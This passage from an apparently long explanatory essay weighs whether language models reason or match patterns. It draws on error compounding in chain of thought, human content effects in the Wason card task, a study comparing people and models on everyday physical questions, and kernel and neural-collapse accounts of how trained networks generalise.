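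Chain of thought lets language models work in a similar way, because each step a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model can use 50 reasoning moves, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking where an object is. Ten steps then allow $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$, different sequences. A training text of ten trillion words would contain only one in ten thousand of them, even if a different sequence began at every word.

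For example, the whole scene with the soup on the table is rare in writing, but people often write that a stove heats what is on it and that hot food cools when nothing is heating it. A model that writes down where the soup is and then applies these two facts reaches the answer "colder" without having seen the whole scene before.

Knowing 50 moves doesn't tell a model which one to make next. If only one sequence of ten moves solves the problem, choosing at random will almost never find it. Resemblance could guide the choice, but only if the model represents a half-finished solution as similar to earlier ones in which the same move helped. So this argument still depends on good representations, though they only have to represent the current step correctly, not the whole problem.

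This somewhat weakens Chollet's distinction between recalling a method and making one. His resourceful pupil, who knows only the four operations, works out how to solve $ax + b = c$. Starting from $c$, the pupil can add, subtract, multiply by or divide by any of the three numbers, which gives 12 possible moves and 144 sequences of two. One of those sequences is to subtract $b$ and then divide by $a$. The pupil's method is a new arrangement of known moves, so a model that can search among arrangements could find it too. A problem that needed a move the model didn't have would be much harder, and the argument from steps doesn't show how a model could solve it.

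Errors are the main difficulty. If each step is right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, all $n$ steps are right with probability $p^n$:

| Accuracy of each step | 2 steps all right | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* criticises Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer code, for being bad at chaining components together, whereas a person who can chain two things can chain many. Unreliable steps would produce this failure without any deeper limit. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes two steps about half the time and five steps only 17% of the time. People's errors compound in the same way, but people go back and check their work. If a model with 95% accuracy per step catches and repairs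 nine in ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 99.5%, and its chance of getting ten steps right rises from 60% to 95%.

The table also shows how gradual improvement can look sudden. Another commenter compared giving a long answer to crossing a bridge where one misstep means a fall. Progress seems to jump if researchers count only successful crossings, but it is smoother if they measure how far each attempt gets. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will nearly always fail a hundred-step task, but at 99.9% it will usually succeed.

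Steve Byrnes's claim that GPT-type models can't go more than a couple of steps beyond familiar concepts could therefore be true of a model for two reasons. Its steps might be unreliable, in which case it should get further as they improve. Or it might lack the concepts it needs to go further, in which case making its existing steps more accurate won't help.

### From toy networks to language models

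Large language models are much harder to analyse than a network that adds, so the evidence about them is less direct. Some of it comes from models of intermediate size. Kenneth Li and co-workers (2022) trained a language model on lists of Othello moves and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation in the middle of a game, the model's predictions of the next move changed to match the altered board. We would not expect this from a model that only compared the list of moves with similar lists.

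Language models are pretrained only to predict the next word, as critics often point out, but that describes the task rather than the method the models learn. The clock network was trained only to predict the symbol after an equals sign, and it learned to do this using trigonometry. For a language model, keeping track of where the soup is might be a good way to predict the next line of a story about a kitchen. We can't tell from the training task alone whether language models do this.

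Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) further trained Google's PaLM model on technical text, after which it solved about half the problems in a hard mathematics test. They searched the training text for the 100 problems the model did best on and found none of them. The model also did no worse when they changed the wording or the numbers. These results are strong evidence against retrieval but much weaker evidence against interpolation, because a problem with new numbers can be solved by the same method.

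The psychologist Gary Marcus was unimpressed by this kind of progress. In a 2022 exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, he granted that each GPT model was better than the one before, but attributed this mainly to larger sets of data about how people use words. He thought the models still lacked "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and a colleague could find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

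Alexander turned down the bet because he expected Marcus to win it, but he didn't think such failures showed what Marcus thought they did. GPT-2, with about a billion weights, failed on many questions, and GPT-3, with about a hundred times as many weights, failed on fewer. Marcus couldn't name a kind of reasoning problem that no later model would solve, so Alexander saw no reason why progress should stop short of human level. He also doubted that modelling the world was a separate ability that networks either have or lack. He thought it might develop out of pattern-matching, as a network builds layers of abstraction to predict its data better.

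Alexander was right on the narrow point, since a list of one model's mistakes is not evidence of what its successors can't do. But he argued for continued progress by extending a trend, which could stop. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether scaling would be enough. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a standard. The best models did better than the average adult on the everyday questions that Studdiford and Lupyan used in 2026, though that is a different test.

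### When a representation puts a problem in the wrong place

The defenders' position has a cost. If a network relies on its representation to bring a new problem close to the right examples, it will fail whenever the representation brings it close to the wrong ones. In the notation used earlier, with $f(x)$ for the correct answer to problem $x$, the representation has to satisfy

$$D\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(x_i)\big) \le r \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \approx f(x_i)$$

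Training enforces something like this for the training examples. Nothing guarantees it for a problem the network hasn't met.

A representation that suits one task can also be wrong for another. The angle of the sum puts (3, 4) and (5, 2) in the same place, which works for addition but not for multiplication, because their products are 12 and 10. FaceNet recognises people by discarding differences in lighting, so its 128 numbers would be a poor guide to a photograph's time of day. A language model that represents scenes mainly by their objects and actions would misplace the example of the soup on the table for the same reason.

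Even the clock network depends on its training data in this way. It trained on 30% of all pairs, so each of the 113 numbers appeared in dozens of them, and the network had many chances to learn where that number belongs on the circle. If the researchers had left out every pair containing 50, the network would have had no information about where to put 50 as an input, and so no basis for adding it to anything. It solved new pairs by applying a method it had already learned to numbers it had already seen. Hasson and colleagues' networks for continuing sine waves also learned internal representations, but they still failed outside the range of their training data.

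Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues in a March 2026 interview quoted in *Podcast: Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* that language models only pretend to be intelligent. He thinks this doesn't matter for many tasks, provided one stays within "the region in which the pretense is actually effective". A defender of learned representations can accept that such a region exists without agreeing that the models are pretending. On that view, the region ends where the representation starts to misplace problems, which could be far from anything in the training text or, as with the soup, only one changed detail away. Finding that edge takes experiments on particular models, and the answer for one may not hold for the next.

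## The case that everyday human reasoning is pattern-matching too

When Studdiford and Lupyan asked people the question about the soup on the table, only 31% chose the correct answer, "colder", fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. Most made the mistake that critics expect from a language model. This result is awkward for people who say that models only match patterns, because they usually assume that humans do something better.

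Pattern-matching and reasoning may not be opposites. On this view, someone who reads about soup, a table and a stove bases their answer on the whole scene, including details that shouldn't matter, rather than on a general rule about heat. If people usually reason this way, a model that does the same isn't failing to reason.

### Brains that fit without finding the rule

Hasson and colleagues propose a theory of learning, covering both brains and artificial networks, that would support this view. In what they call "direct fit", a system adjusts a huge number of connections to a huge number of examples until its responses suit its surroundings, without working out the rules that produced those examples. They compare this to natural selection, which produced wings without any understanding of aerodynamics. The human brain has over 100 trillion adjustable connections, so it has plenty of capacity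 to learn this way.

Hasson and colleagues' main human example is face recognition. People know roughly 5,000 faces, and they are worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups they rarely meet. A general rule for telling faces apart should work just as well on those groups, but a system fitted to the faces around it would do worse. Hasson and colleagues expect the face-recognition network FaceNet to show the same weakness if it is trained only on Western faces.

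Some later work on vision supports this view. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* simulates how newborn chicks learn to recognise objects and concludes that direct fit is a viable way to learn to see. The simulations don't show that chicks actually learn this way, and seeing is quite different from commonsense reasoning, such as judging what a stove will do to soup.

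The amount of data is a more serious difficulty. Hasson and colleagues cite an estimate that a child hears several million words a year. At five million, a twenty-year-old has heard 100 million, and a training text of ten trillion words is 100,000 times as large. So people can't cover the space of possible sentences as densely as a language model does. Hasson and colleagues would answer that words are a small part of what a child takes in, alongside sights, the results of the child's own actions and other people's corrections. They admit this input is hard to measure, so the answer is plausible but untested.

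Hasson and colleagues don't claim that direct fit explains all of human thought. People also invent mathematics, look for general laws and cope with situations unlike any they have met, and these abilities seem to them out of reach for direct-fit models. They think such abilities must grow out of direct fit, since the brain has nothing else to build them from, but they leave open how.

### Four cards and a drinking age

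The classic evidence that content affects human reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule.

The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break it. In early experiments with a similar rule about vowels and even numbers, 4% of people picked exactly the right two cards, and 46% picked the two the rule mentions.

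Now suppose the cards stand for people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people now choose the correct cards, "beer" and "16", although the two puzzles have the same logical form. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, review this work and note that even academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract version.

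People's beliefs also interfere with how they judge arguments. Given that every student reads and that some readers write essays, many people say it follows that some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept the argument when "write essays" becomes "are professors" and the conclusion is that some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, need not be students. In one experiment, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when they found the conclusion believable.

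Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of these tasks to people and to models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, and found similar effects in both. People who spent longer on the card puzzle did better, but mainly when the rule was realistic.

These effects show that people don't simply apply logic to the form of a problem, but they don't show that people match patterns instead. The bar puzzle changes the task as well as the content. With letters, you test whether a rule is true, while in the bar you accept the rule and look for someone breaking it. A person could follow an exact procedure for each task and still score differently on the two.

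*Optimal data selection* argues that the popular choice of D and 3 is rational if people are weighing evidence by probability instead of trying to refute the rule. Suppose you suspect that a certain berry causes a rash. It makes sense to ask people with the rash what they ate, which is equivalent to turning over the 3. Questioning the millions of people without a rash would be a waste of time.

*On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* describes 16 theories of the card task, including some built on formal logic and others on probability. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, reports a review of 228 experiments whose results fit a two-part account, in which people pick the cards that match the rule by intuition and the cards that could refute it by deliberation. If that is right, people do something like pattern-matching first and can do better when they stop to think.

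### People and models on the same everyday questions

Logic puzzles are unusual tasks, so Studdiford and Lupyan used ordinary scenes. They wrote 433 short questions in 11 categories, each with two possible answers. Some ask for an outcome, as the soup question does. Others give the outcome and ask for the cause. In one, a glass on a table breaks, and the choice is whether Ali bumped the lamp or the glass. They tested 46 language models and 142 people, who answered 55 questions each.

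People averaged only 71%, where guessing gives 50%. Of the models, gemma-4-12b matched people's answers best and scored 61%. It is a fairly small Google model whose weights anyone can download. The averages below come from eight of the categories. The last column is the model's internal score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, so a negative number means it tended to prefer the wrong answer.

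| Kind of question | People correct (%) | gemma-4-12b's lead for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92 | 15.7 |
| An action leaves its state unchanged | 79 | 2.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88 | 12.0 |
| An action leaves it where it was | 70 | −1.0 |
| Front, behind, left, right: distant places | 75 | 4.5 |
| Front, behind, left, right: nearby objects | 67 | 1.3 |
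| Compass directions: distant places | 64 | −2.5 |
| Compass directions: nearby objects | 58 | −7.3 |

People and the model found nearly the same things hard. Both tended to expect an action to have an effect even when it shouldn't. Across all 11 categories and both forms of question, the correlation between the model's lead and people's accuracy was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

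That figure compares 22 averages, and averaging hides a lot of disagreement about single questions. Studdiford and Lupyan ran a harder test, in which they kept a scene fixed and changed one word that shouldn't matter. They used six scenes and 16 words for each. When Ali turns on the stove while coffee is on the table, 79% of people said the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% said this when the word was "stew". Across these 96 questions, the correlation between people and gemma-4-12b was 0.40, a real but much weaker resemblance.

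In Studdiford and Lupyan's best-known example, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, and the same would be true of a painting. They report that both people and models do better with Chicago than with the painting. They suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene such as a museum, where few people think in compass directions, while Chicago brings to mind an outdoor scene in which north and south are fixed.

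This explanation doesn't fit their results very well. It implies that questions about front and behind should be easier with nearby objects than with distant places, and their discussion says they were. But their averages show the opposite, with 67% correct for nearby objects and 75% for distant places. Individual questions don't always follow the pattern either. 65% of people were right about a box to the north, but only 50% about Milwaukee. Content does make a difference here, but the reason is less clear than the example suggests.

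To check whether people were just careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong, asking them to justify their answers. Getting a question wrong the first time raised the odds of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.8, and people wrote reasons for their wrong answers. So carelessness can't explain most of the errors.

People may also have understood some questions differently from the researchers, which this check does not rule out. For example, readers told that Ali turns on the stove could reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the soup. In another question, Ali is close to a bowling ball and throws it. The official answer is that the ball is still close to Ali, presumably because it is heavy, but fewer than 10% of people agreed. Someone with a different but reasonable reading of these questions would give the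 same "wrong" answer twice and be able to defend it. Since models learn from human writing, they would probably pick up the same readings.

### Which parts of a model produce human-like answers?

Similar answers can come from different methods, so Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the models. A transformer contains many small components called attention heads, which pass information from one word to another. The paper often calls them neurons, though a head is larger than a neuron. The researchers wanted to know which heads respond to the structure of a scene and which to its incidental content.

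They worked as follows:

1. For each question, they wrote three variants that change the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and three that don't, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain".
2. They ran the model on a variant and recorded what one head did.
3. They ran the model on the original question, but with that head's activity replaced by the recording.
4. They measured how much the replacement reduced the model's lead for the right answer.

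If $L$ is the lead on the original question and $L'$ the lead after the replacement, the effect of the head is

$$\Delta = L - L'$$

Suppose the lead is 4 (these numbers are invented). Copying in a head's activity from the "mountain" variant cuts it to 1, so $\Delta = 3$. Copying in its activity from the "south" variant cuts the lead only to 3.5, so $\Delta = 0.5$. This head responds mostly to content. Studdiford and Lupyan averaged these effects over all the questions and ranked the heads by the difference.

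They found heads of both kinds. The activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which questions people would get wrong. In most comparisons, it explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variation in people's accuracy than the activity of the structure-sensitive heads did. This advantage fell to between 0.3 and 5 points once the researchers controlled for question type and simple word statistics.

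Next they switched off heads by setting the heads' output to zero. Switching off even a few content-sensitive heads made gemma-4-12b's answers much less like people's. Switching off structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same held on average across 15 open models, and on the questions that differ by a single word.

This is better evidence than matching scores, because it identifies parts of the model that cause the resemblance. But the experiment measured how human-like a model's answers were, not how the model gets answers right. A model could use structure-sensitive heads to work out what happens to the soup while other heads push it towards human-like mistakes. Across the 15 models, switching off content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than switching off random heads, so some of the lost resemblance may have come from general damage.

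The method also partly guarantees the result for the single-word questions. When two questions are identical except that one has "coffee" and the other "stew", only a head that responds to such words could explain why people answer them differently. The resemblance between these heads' variation and people's is still informative, because the heads could have responded to quite different features of the words.

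### Knowing a rule and using it

Studdiford and Lupyan distinguish performance, how a system does on a particular task, from competence, what its internal representations would allow it to do. A person could have a sound model of heat and fail to use it on one question, and a system could give perfectly consistent answers by means that depend on content throughout. Behaviour alone doesn't show which is happening, so they looked inside the models, but nobody can do the same experiment on a person's thoughts.

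When the soup question gave the outcome, that the soup got colder, and asked whether it had been on the table or the stove, 95% of people chose the table. Only about 18 people saw each question, but the gap between 31% and 95% is too large to be explained by the small sample. So nearly everyone has the relevant knowledge, but one form of the question fails to bring it out. Lupyan found something similar in earlier work on odd and even numbers. People who can state the rule sometimes call 798 odd, and many who get it right still say that it is "less even" than 400.

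Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people's errors are too consistent and predictable to dismiss as lapses in performance. That doesn't quite follow, because limited time and memory can produce regular errors in someone who is following a procedure. For example, people make predictably more mistakes in long multiplication as the numbers get longer, even though they know the method. Studdiford and Lupyan mention this rival explanation themselves.

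They define pattern-matching as responding to the whole scene, including its content, by relating it to knowledge at various levels of abstraction. This is closest to interpolation, but it would also cover a learned procedure that people start only when the content suggests it. Their results count against a procedure that ignores content completely, and few people would claim that we reason about soup that way.

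The pattern also does not have to lie in familiar words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in sentences with nonsense, and language models could often recover the meaning. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The nonsense words give no help, so the model must be using the structure around them. A critic who means this kind of matching concedes much more about what models can do than one who means that "glass" often occurs near "breaks".

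### Models that make fewer human mistakes

The strongest models in the study fit this account least well. DeepSeek-R1 (90% right) and GPT-5.2 (87%) answered less like people because they avoided many of the mistakes people make. If human-like errors are a sign of pattern-matching, then making fewer of them should count as evidence that these models do something else, at least on these questions.

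Studdiford and Lupyan prefer to think that the better models still match patterns but have learned, perhaps in later stages of training, to form abstractions that suit the task. They acknowledge that they can't draw strong conclusions because they couldn't inspect these models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on the questions that people found harder, which hints at some continuity with people. But a careful procedure would also need more steps for a harder question, so this result is compatible with either explanation.

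When people and models make the same errors, they may arrive at them differently. Language models learn to predict what people write, so a model could pick up human errors about stoves from human text without the reasoning that led people to them. The resemblance also depends on the task, since people and models err in opposite directions on altered versions of well-known riddles.

The evidence that content affects everyday human reasoning is strong, but the evidence that people and models share a mechanism is much weaker. The first is enough to weaken a common argument that models don't reason. If answering from the whole content of a scene means that a system isn't reasoning, then most people weren't reasoning about the soup either. A critic who rejects that conclusion needs a different objection, such as Chollet's. He denies that models can put together a method they haven't learned, and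 people's mistakes about the soup have no bearing on that claim.

None of this makes models more trustworthy. Gemma-4-12b and DeepSeek-R1 may both be pattern-matchers in Studdiford and Lupyan's sense, yet one is wrong four times as often as the other on the same questions. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know its error rate on the task, which can't be learned from whether it is a pattern-matcher. Having a person check the answers may help less than expected when a model errs like people, because the checker will tend to miss the same mistakes.

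## What the mathematics says about networks as nearest-neighbour methods

Nearest-neighbour methods have no fixed limit on their performance, although people who describe a network this way usually mean that it can't do much. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, given unlimited stored cases, copying the answer from the single nearest case produces at most twice as many errors as the best possible method.

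The proof is short when there are only two outcomes. Suppose that 90% of falls with a certain hardness and fragility end in a break. Someone who knows only those two numbers can do no better than to predict a break every time, and will be wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited cases, the nearest stored fall has almost exactly the same hardness and fragility as the new one, so it also had a 90% chance of ending in a break. Copying it gives the wrong answer when the two falls end differently, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. In general, if the best method is wrong with probability $r$, the copying method is wrong with probability

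$$2r(1-r) \le 2r$$

When every question has a definite answer, $r$ is 0 and the copying method also makes no errors. Using more neighbours removes the factor of two. Charles Stone showed in 1977 that the error falls to the lowest possible level if the number of neighbours keeps growing with the data but shrinks as a share of it.

So even pure retrieval can be as good as any other method if it has enough stored cases. But the guarantee only covers new cases from the same source as the stored ones, so it doesn't apply to soup on a table if the source never produces such scenes. It also requires the nearest stored case to be close to the new one, which takes an enormous amount of data when the inputs have many dimensions.

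### Nearness in many dimensions

Suppose each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and we want a grid of stored cases spaced 0.1 apart. A list of one number requires ten cases, a list of two requires 100, and a list of 20 requires $10^{20}$, which is ten million times the number of words in a ten-trillion-word training text. Even then, a new case in the middle of a grid cell differs from its nearest stored case by 0.05 on each of the 20 numbers, so the distance between them is $0.05 \times \sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22.

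Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. In a square with sides of length 1, some pairs of random points nearly touch and others are more than 1 apart. In a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, the average distance is about 12.9 and nearly all pairs are between 12.2 and 13.6 apart, so the nearest stored case is hardly nearer than the rest.

Real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, for example, and photographs are a tiny fraction of them. If the inputs lie near a four-dimensional surface, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs about 10,000 cases. A nearest-neighbour method can therefore work well if its representation keeps the few features that matter and drops the rest. Otherwise, it will need an impractical amount of data.

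### Writing a trained network as a sum of similarities

None of this shows that a network is a nearest-neighbour method in the first place. The best-known argument that it is comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine is a softer relative of the nearest-neighbour method. It compares a new input $x$ with every stored example $x_i$, using a similarity measure $K$ called a kernel, and adds up the results:

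$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$$

Each $a_i$ is a weight on one example, and $b$ is a starting value.

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. It repeatedly adjusts the network's weights $w_j$ to reduce the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Domingos asked how this changes the output $y(x)$ for an input outside the training data. The derivation needs only school calculus:

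1. If the steps are very small, each weight moves downhill at a rate equal to the slope of the loss: $\frac{dw_j}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$.
2. As the weights move, the output for $x$ changes by the sum of their effects: $\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y(x)}{\partial w_j}\frac{dw_j}{dt}$.
3. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs for the training examples, so $\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \sum_i L'_i \frac{\partial y(x_i)}{\partial w_j}$. Here $L'_i$ is how fast the loss rises as the output for example $i$ rises. It is positive if that output is too high and negative if it is too low.
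4. Combining these and grouping the terms by example gives $\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i L'_i K_t(x, x_i)$, where $K_t(x, x_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial y(x)}{\partial w_j}\frac{\partial y(x_i)}{\partial w_j}$.
5. Adding up the changes over the whole of training, from the untrained network's output $y_0(x)$, gives

$$y(x) = y_0(x) - \sum_i \int L'_i\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$$

The quantity $K_t$ measures how similar two inputs are. It is large when a small change to the weights that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. Suppose a network trains on a sentence about tea going cold on a counter. If the resulting weight change also makes "colder" more probable for soup on a table, the two scenes are similar in this sense, even if their descriptions share few words.

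Domingos defines the path kernel as the total of $K_t$ over training, $K(x, x_i) = \int K_t(x, x_i)\,dt$. Multiplying and dividing each term in step 5 by this kernel gives the formula for a kernel machine. The weight $a_i$ is then minus the average of $L'_i$ over training, with each moment weighted by how similar $x$ and $x_i$ were at that moment.

The smallest possible models show how little the formula restricts the answers. Each model below has one weight $w$ that starts at 0, and trains on a single example from the parabola $y = x^2$, the point (3, 9). In models this simple, the similarity measure doesn't change during training, so each answer is the total weight on the example times the similarity.

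| Model | Similarity of $x$ to the example | Weight on the example | Answer at $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = w$ | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| $y = wx$ | $3x$ | 1 | 30 |
| $y = wx^2$ | $9x^2$ | 1/9 | 100 |

The model $y = w$ copies the stored answer, as a one-nearest-neighbour method would, while $y = wx^2$ gets the parabola exactly right, even far from its only example. Yet both models compute their answer as a weight multiplied by a similarity to that example. In the parabola model, 10 is more similar to 3 (900) than 3 is to itself (81), so similarity in Domingos's sense need not mean nearness.

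Domingos drew a much stronger conclusion. He described kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data", and he doubted the common view that networks discover new representations. He argued that a network's design fixes the available features in advance, and training only selects among them. He also thought the formula helped to explain why networks can get worse quickly as questions move away from the nearest training example. But he pointed out that inputs that are far apart can still be close under the path kernel, as the peaks of a sine wave can be. This concedes most of what defenders of learned representations need, because if a network applies the same learned procedure to two questions, training on one will tend to change its answer to the other, which makes them similar under the path kernel.

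### Weights that depend on the question

In an ordinary kernel machine, each example has the same weight for every new question. Domingos acknowledged that his weights vary with the question, because the average in $a_i$ depends on $x$. The starting value $b$ also depends on $x$, since it is the untrained network's answer to $x$.

This is a bigger concession than it may appear. If the weights can depend on $x$, one can write any function $h(x)$ in the same form. With $m$ examples and any similarity measure that is never zero, it is enough to set

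$$a_i(x) = \frac{h(x)}{m\,K(x, x_i)}$$

The sum then equals $h(x)$, whatever $h$ is, so we can learn almost nothing about how a network behaves from the final form of Domingos's result. Any information about that is in the particular weights and similarities that training produces.

In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) avoid the problem by stopping at step 5. At any moment in training, the rate of change of the network's output is given exactly by a kernel machine with weights $-L'_i$, which don't depend on $x$. The trained network is the sum of all these changes, so it is more like a very long series of nearest-neighbour methods, each with a slightly different similarity measure, than a single one.

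Domingos's proof also assumes infinitely small steps, which no real training run takes. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed this assumption in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. In each training step, the algorithm calculates the slopes for the training examples once, at the start, but the slopes for a new input change as the weights move. Averaging the new input's slopes along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones makes the sum exact. In general this gives one kernel machine per training step. Bell and colleagues show that these reduce to a single one when $L'_i$ stays constant throughout training, which they arrange for classifiers by treating the final conversion into log-probabilities as part of the network. They also need the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they start the last layer at zero.

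They then used the exact kernel to examine a small classifier and found that it was highly confident in regions far from any training point, where a method whose similarities fade with distance would be unsure. The network's output was a sum of similarities, but those similarities did not fade with distance as "nearest neighbour" suggests.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to several training algorithms used in practice, including Adam. Their version gives only the network's average output over the random choices made in training, with an error proportional to the step size. In a follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, they work out the next correction, which depends on how sharply the loss curves. The sum can include every training example, so the process, which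 they call a kind of memory retrieval, doesn't reproduce an answer from one or a few of them.

Guo and colleagues also find that, after training has settled, the remaining errors are mostly in patterns that the network's similarity measure doesn't capture. For example, the model $y = w$ treats all inputs as equally similar, so it can't learn from any amount of data that the answer depends on $x$. This limit depends on the measure, and the model $y = wx^2$ doesn't have it.

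### The formula applied to a network that calculates

An ideal test would apply the formula to a network whose method is already known. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *ExPLAIND*, using addition on a 113-hour clock, the task on which Nanda and colleagues had found a learned procedure. They derived an exact sum for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, and checked it against a small transformer. The sum reproduced all of the network's decisions when they divided each training step into 100 parts to calculate the averages, but only 75% when they used ten parts.

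So a network can be written as a weighted sum over its training examples and still follow a procedure, because the sum describes how the network got its weights and the procedure is what those weights do with a new pair of numbers.

Eichin and colleagues also saw the similarity measure gradually become suited to addition during training. After the network had memorised its training pairs, the influence of each pair on the others developed a repeating pattern matching the remainders that sums leave on the clock. In the finished network, similarity followed a wave that repeats every 113 hours.

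They then copied the trained network's middle layers into new networks that were otherwise random, and trained these. The new networks could add unfamiliar pairs within 200 steps, compared with 1,939 for the original, and skipped the usual period of memorising. This is strong evidence that the learned layers, and not just the training examples, determined how much learning from one example affected the answers to others.

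Their formula has one more term, for weight decay, which penalises large weights. Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks only memorised their training data. No training example supplies this term directly, but in the last phase of training it outweighed the contribution of the examples. Describing this network only in terms of its stored examples would therefore miss an important part of the explanation.

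There is much less evidence for real language models. Eichin and colleagues took 37 saved versions of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, and simulated one training step from each. Their sum matched the resulting change in the loss on new text to within about one part in 10,000. That accuracy is impressive, but it concerns small changes in average performance. Breaking down a single answer about soup would require tracking the contributions of trillions of words through all of training, which would take enormous amounts of memory and computing.

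### One formula for success and failure

Domingos's proof requires only that the model's output change smoothly as its weights change, so it holds however well or badly the model performs. The same formula applies to a network trained on shuffled answers, which it can only memorise, and to one that has learned to add.

Courtois and colleagues sided with Domingos, but their experiments illustrate this point well. The task was to fill in a shape given only its outline. A simple rule for this is to read along a row of pixels and count the outline marks. After an odd number you are inside the shape, and after an even number you are outside.

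In the easiest version, each row had 64 pixels and two marks, and the network had to say whether the middle pixel lay between them. Comparing raw pixels doesn't work, because moving one mark by one place or by thirty changes the distance between rows by the same amount. Courtois and colleagues trained a network on 1,024 examples by plain gradient descent, the method that Domingos's proof covers. The network then answered correctly for all 2,016 possible rows.

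Harder versions gave mixed results:

- For rows of 128 pixels, they designed a network that could apply the counting rule exactly. With enough channels, training found the rule. After practice on rows with ten marks, the network's error on rows with 20 marks was only about $10^{-7}$.
- With fewer channels, training never found the rule unless it started very near the right weights, even though the smaller networks could represent it.
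- With extra layers, the network did fairly well on ten marks (an error of about 0.001) but ten times worse on 20.
- A standard image network trained on 10,000 two-dimensional shapes achieved an overlap of 99.8% with the right answers on new shapes of the same kind. On one far more intricate shape, the overlap was 51%.

Courtois and colleagues concluded that a network "only learns based on similarity" and that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate. Their results clearly show that extrapolation isn't guaranteed. But the network that learned to count can also be written as a sum of similarities, so relying on similarity can't be why the others failed. The difference must come from the number of channels, the arrangement of layers, the training algorithm or the data.

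The same applies to the argument that a language model can't solve unseen problems because it is a sum of similarities to training examples. The conclusion follows only if the model's similarity measure is a poor one for those problems, and we can establish that only by examining the measure or the model's answers.

### Networks that compare with averages

A different line of work looks at the finished network instead of its training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that sort images into classes, such as cats and ships. They kept training well after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, using three network designs and seven collections of images. A very regular pattern appeared in the last layer, which they named neural collapse:

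- The representations of all the training images in a class shrink towards a single point, their average.
- The averages spread out until they are equally far apart. With ten classes, measured from their common centre, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
- The network's final decision becomes the same as choosing the class whose average is nearest.

That last rule is literally a nearest-neighbour method, but it stores only one average per class. A network trained on 50,000 images in ten classes would compare each new image with ten points. The differences between individual training images have almost disappeared in the last layer, so the network couldn't be looking for the most similar image there. The network can classify a new cat correctly only if the earlier layers put it near the average cat, and we can't tell from the final comparison how they do that.

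Language models meet none of the usual conditions for neural collapse, even if we treat predicting the next word as sorting texts into classes, one for each possible next word. The simple children's stories used in *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) contain 29,233 distinct words and word parts, far more than the number of dimensions in the models' representations. Some of these words and parts are much more common than others. The same opening can also continue in different ways. For example, a comma follows "Once upon a time" in only about three quarters of cases. Developers also rarely train a language model for more than a few passes through its text.

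Even so, Wu and Papyan found a partial collapse in 230 small models, with 3.4 million to 205 million weights. In larger and longer-trained models, texts with the same next word had more tightly grouped representations, and the model more often chose the word whose texts had the nearest average representation. Models with more of this collapse also tended to predict new text better, even when they differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. If the pattern holds in chatbots, a model that answers "colder" does so partly because it has placed the soup question near the average of all the texts that "colder" completes. That average could include weather reports and stories about unfriendly neighbours, so being near it doesn't imply that any one training text resembles the question.

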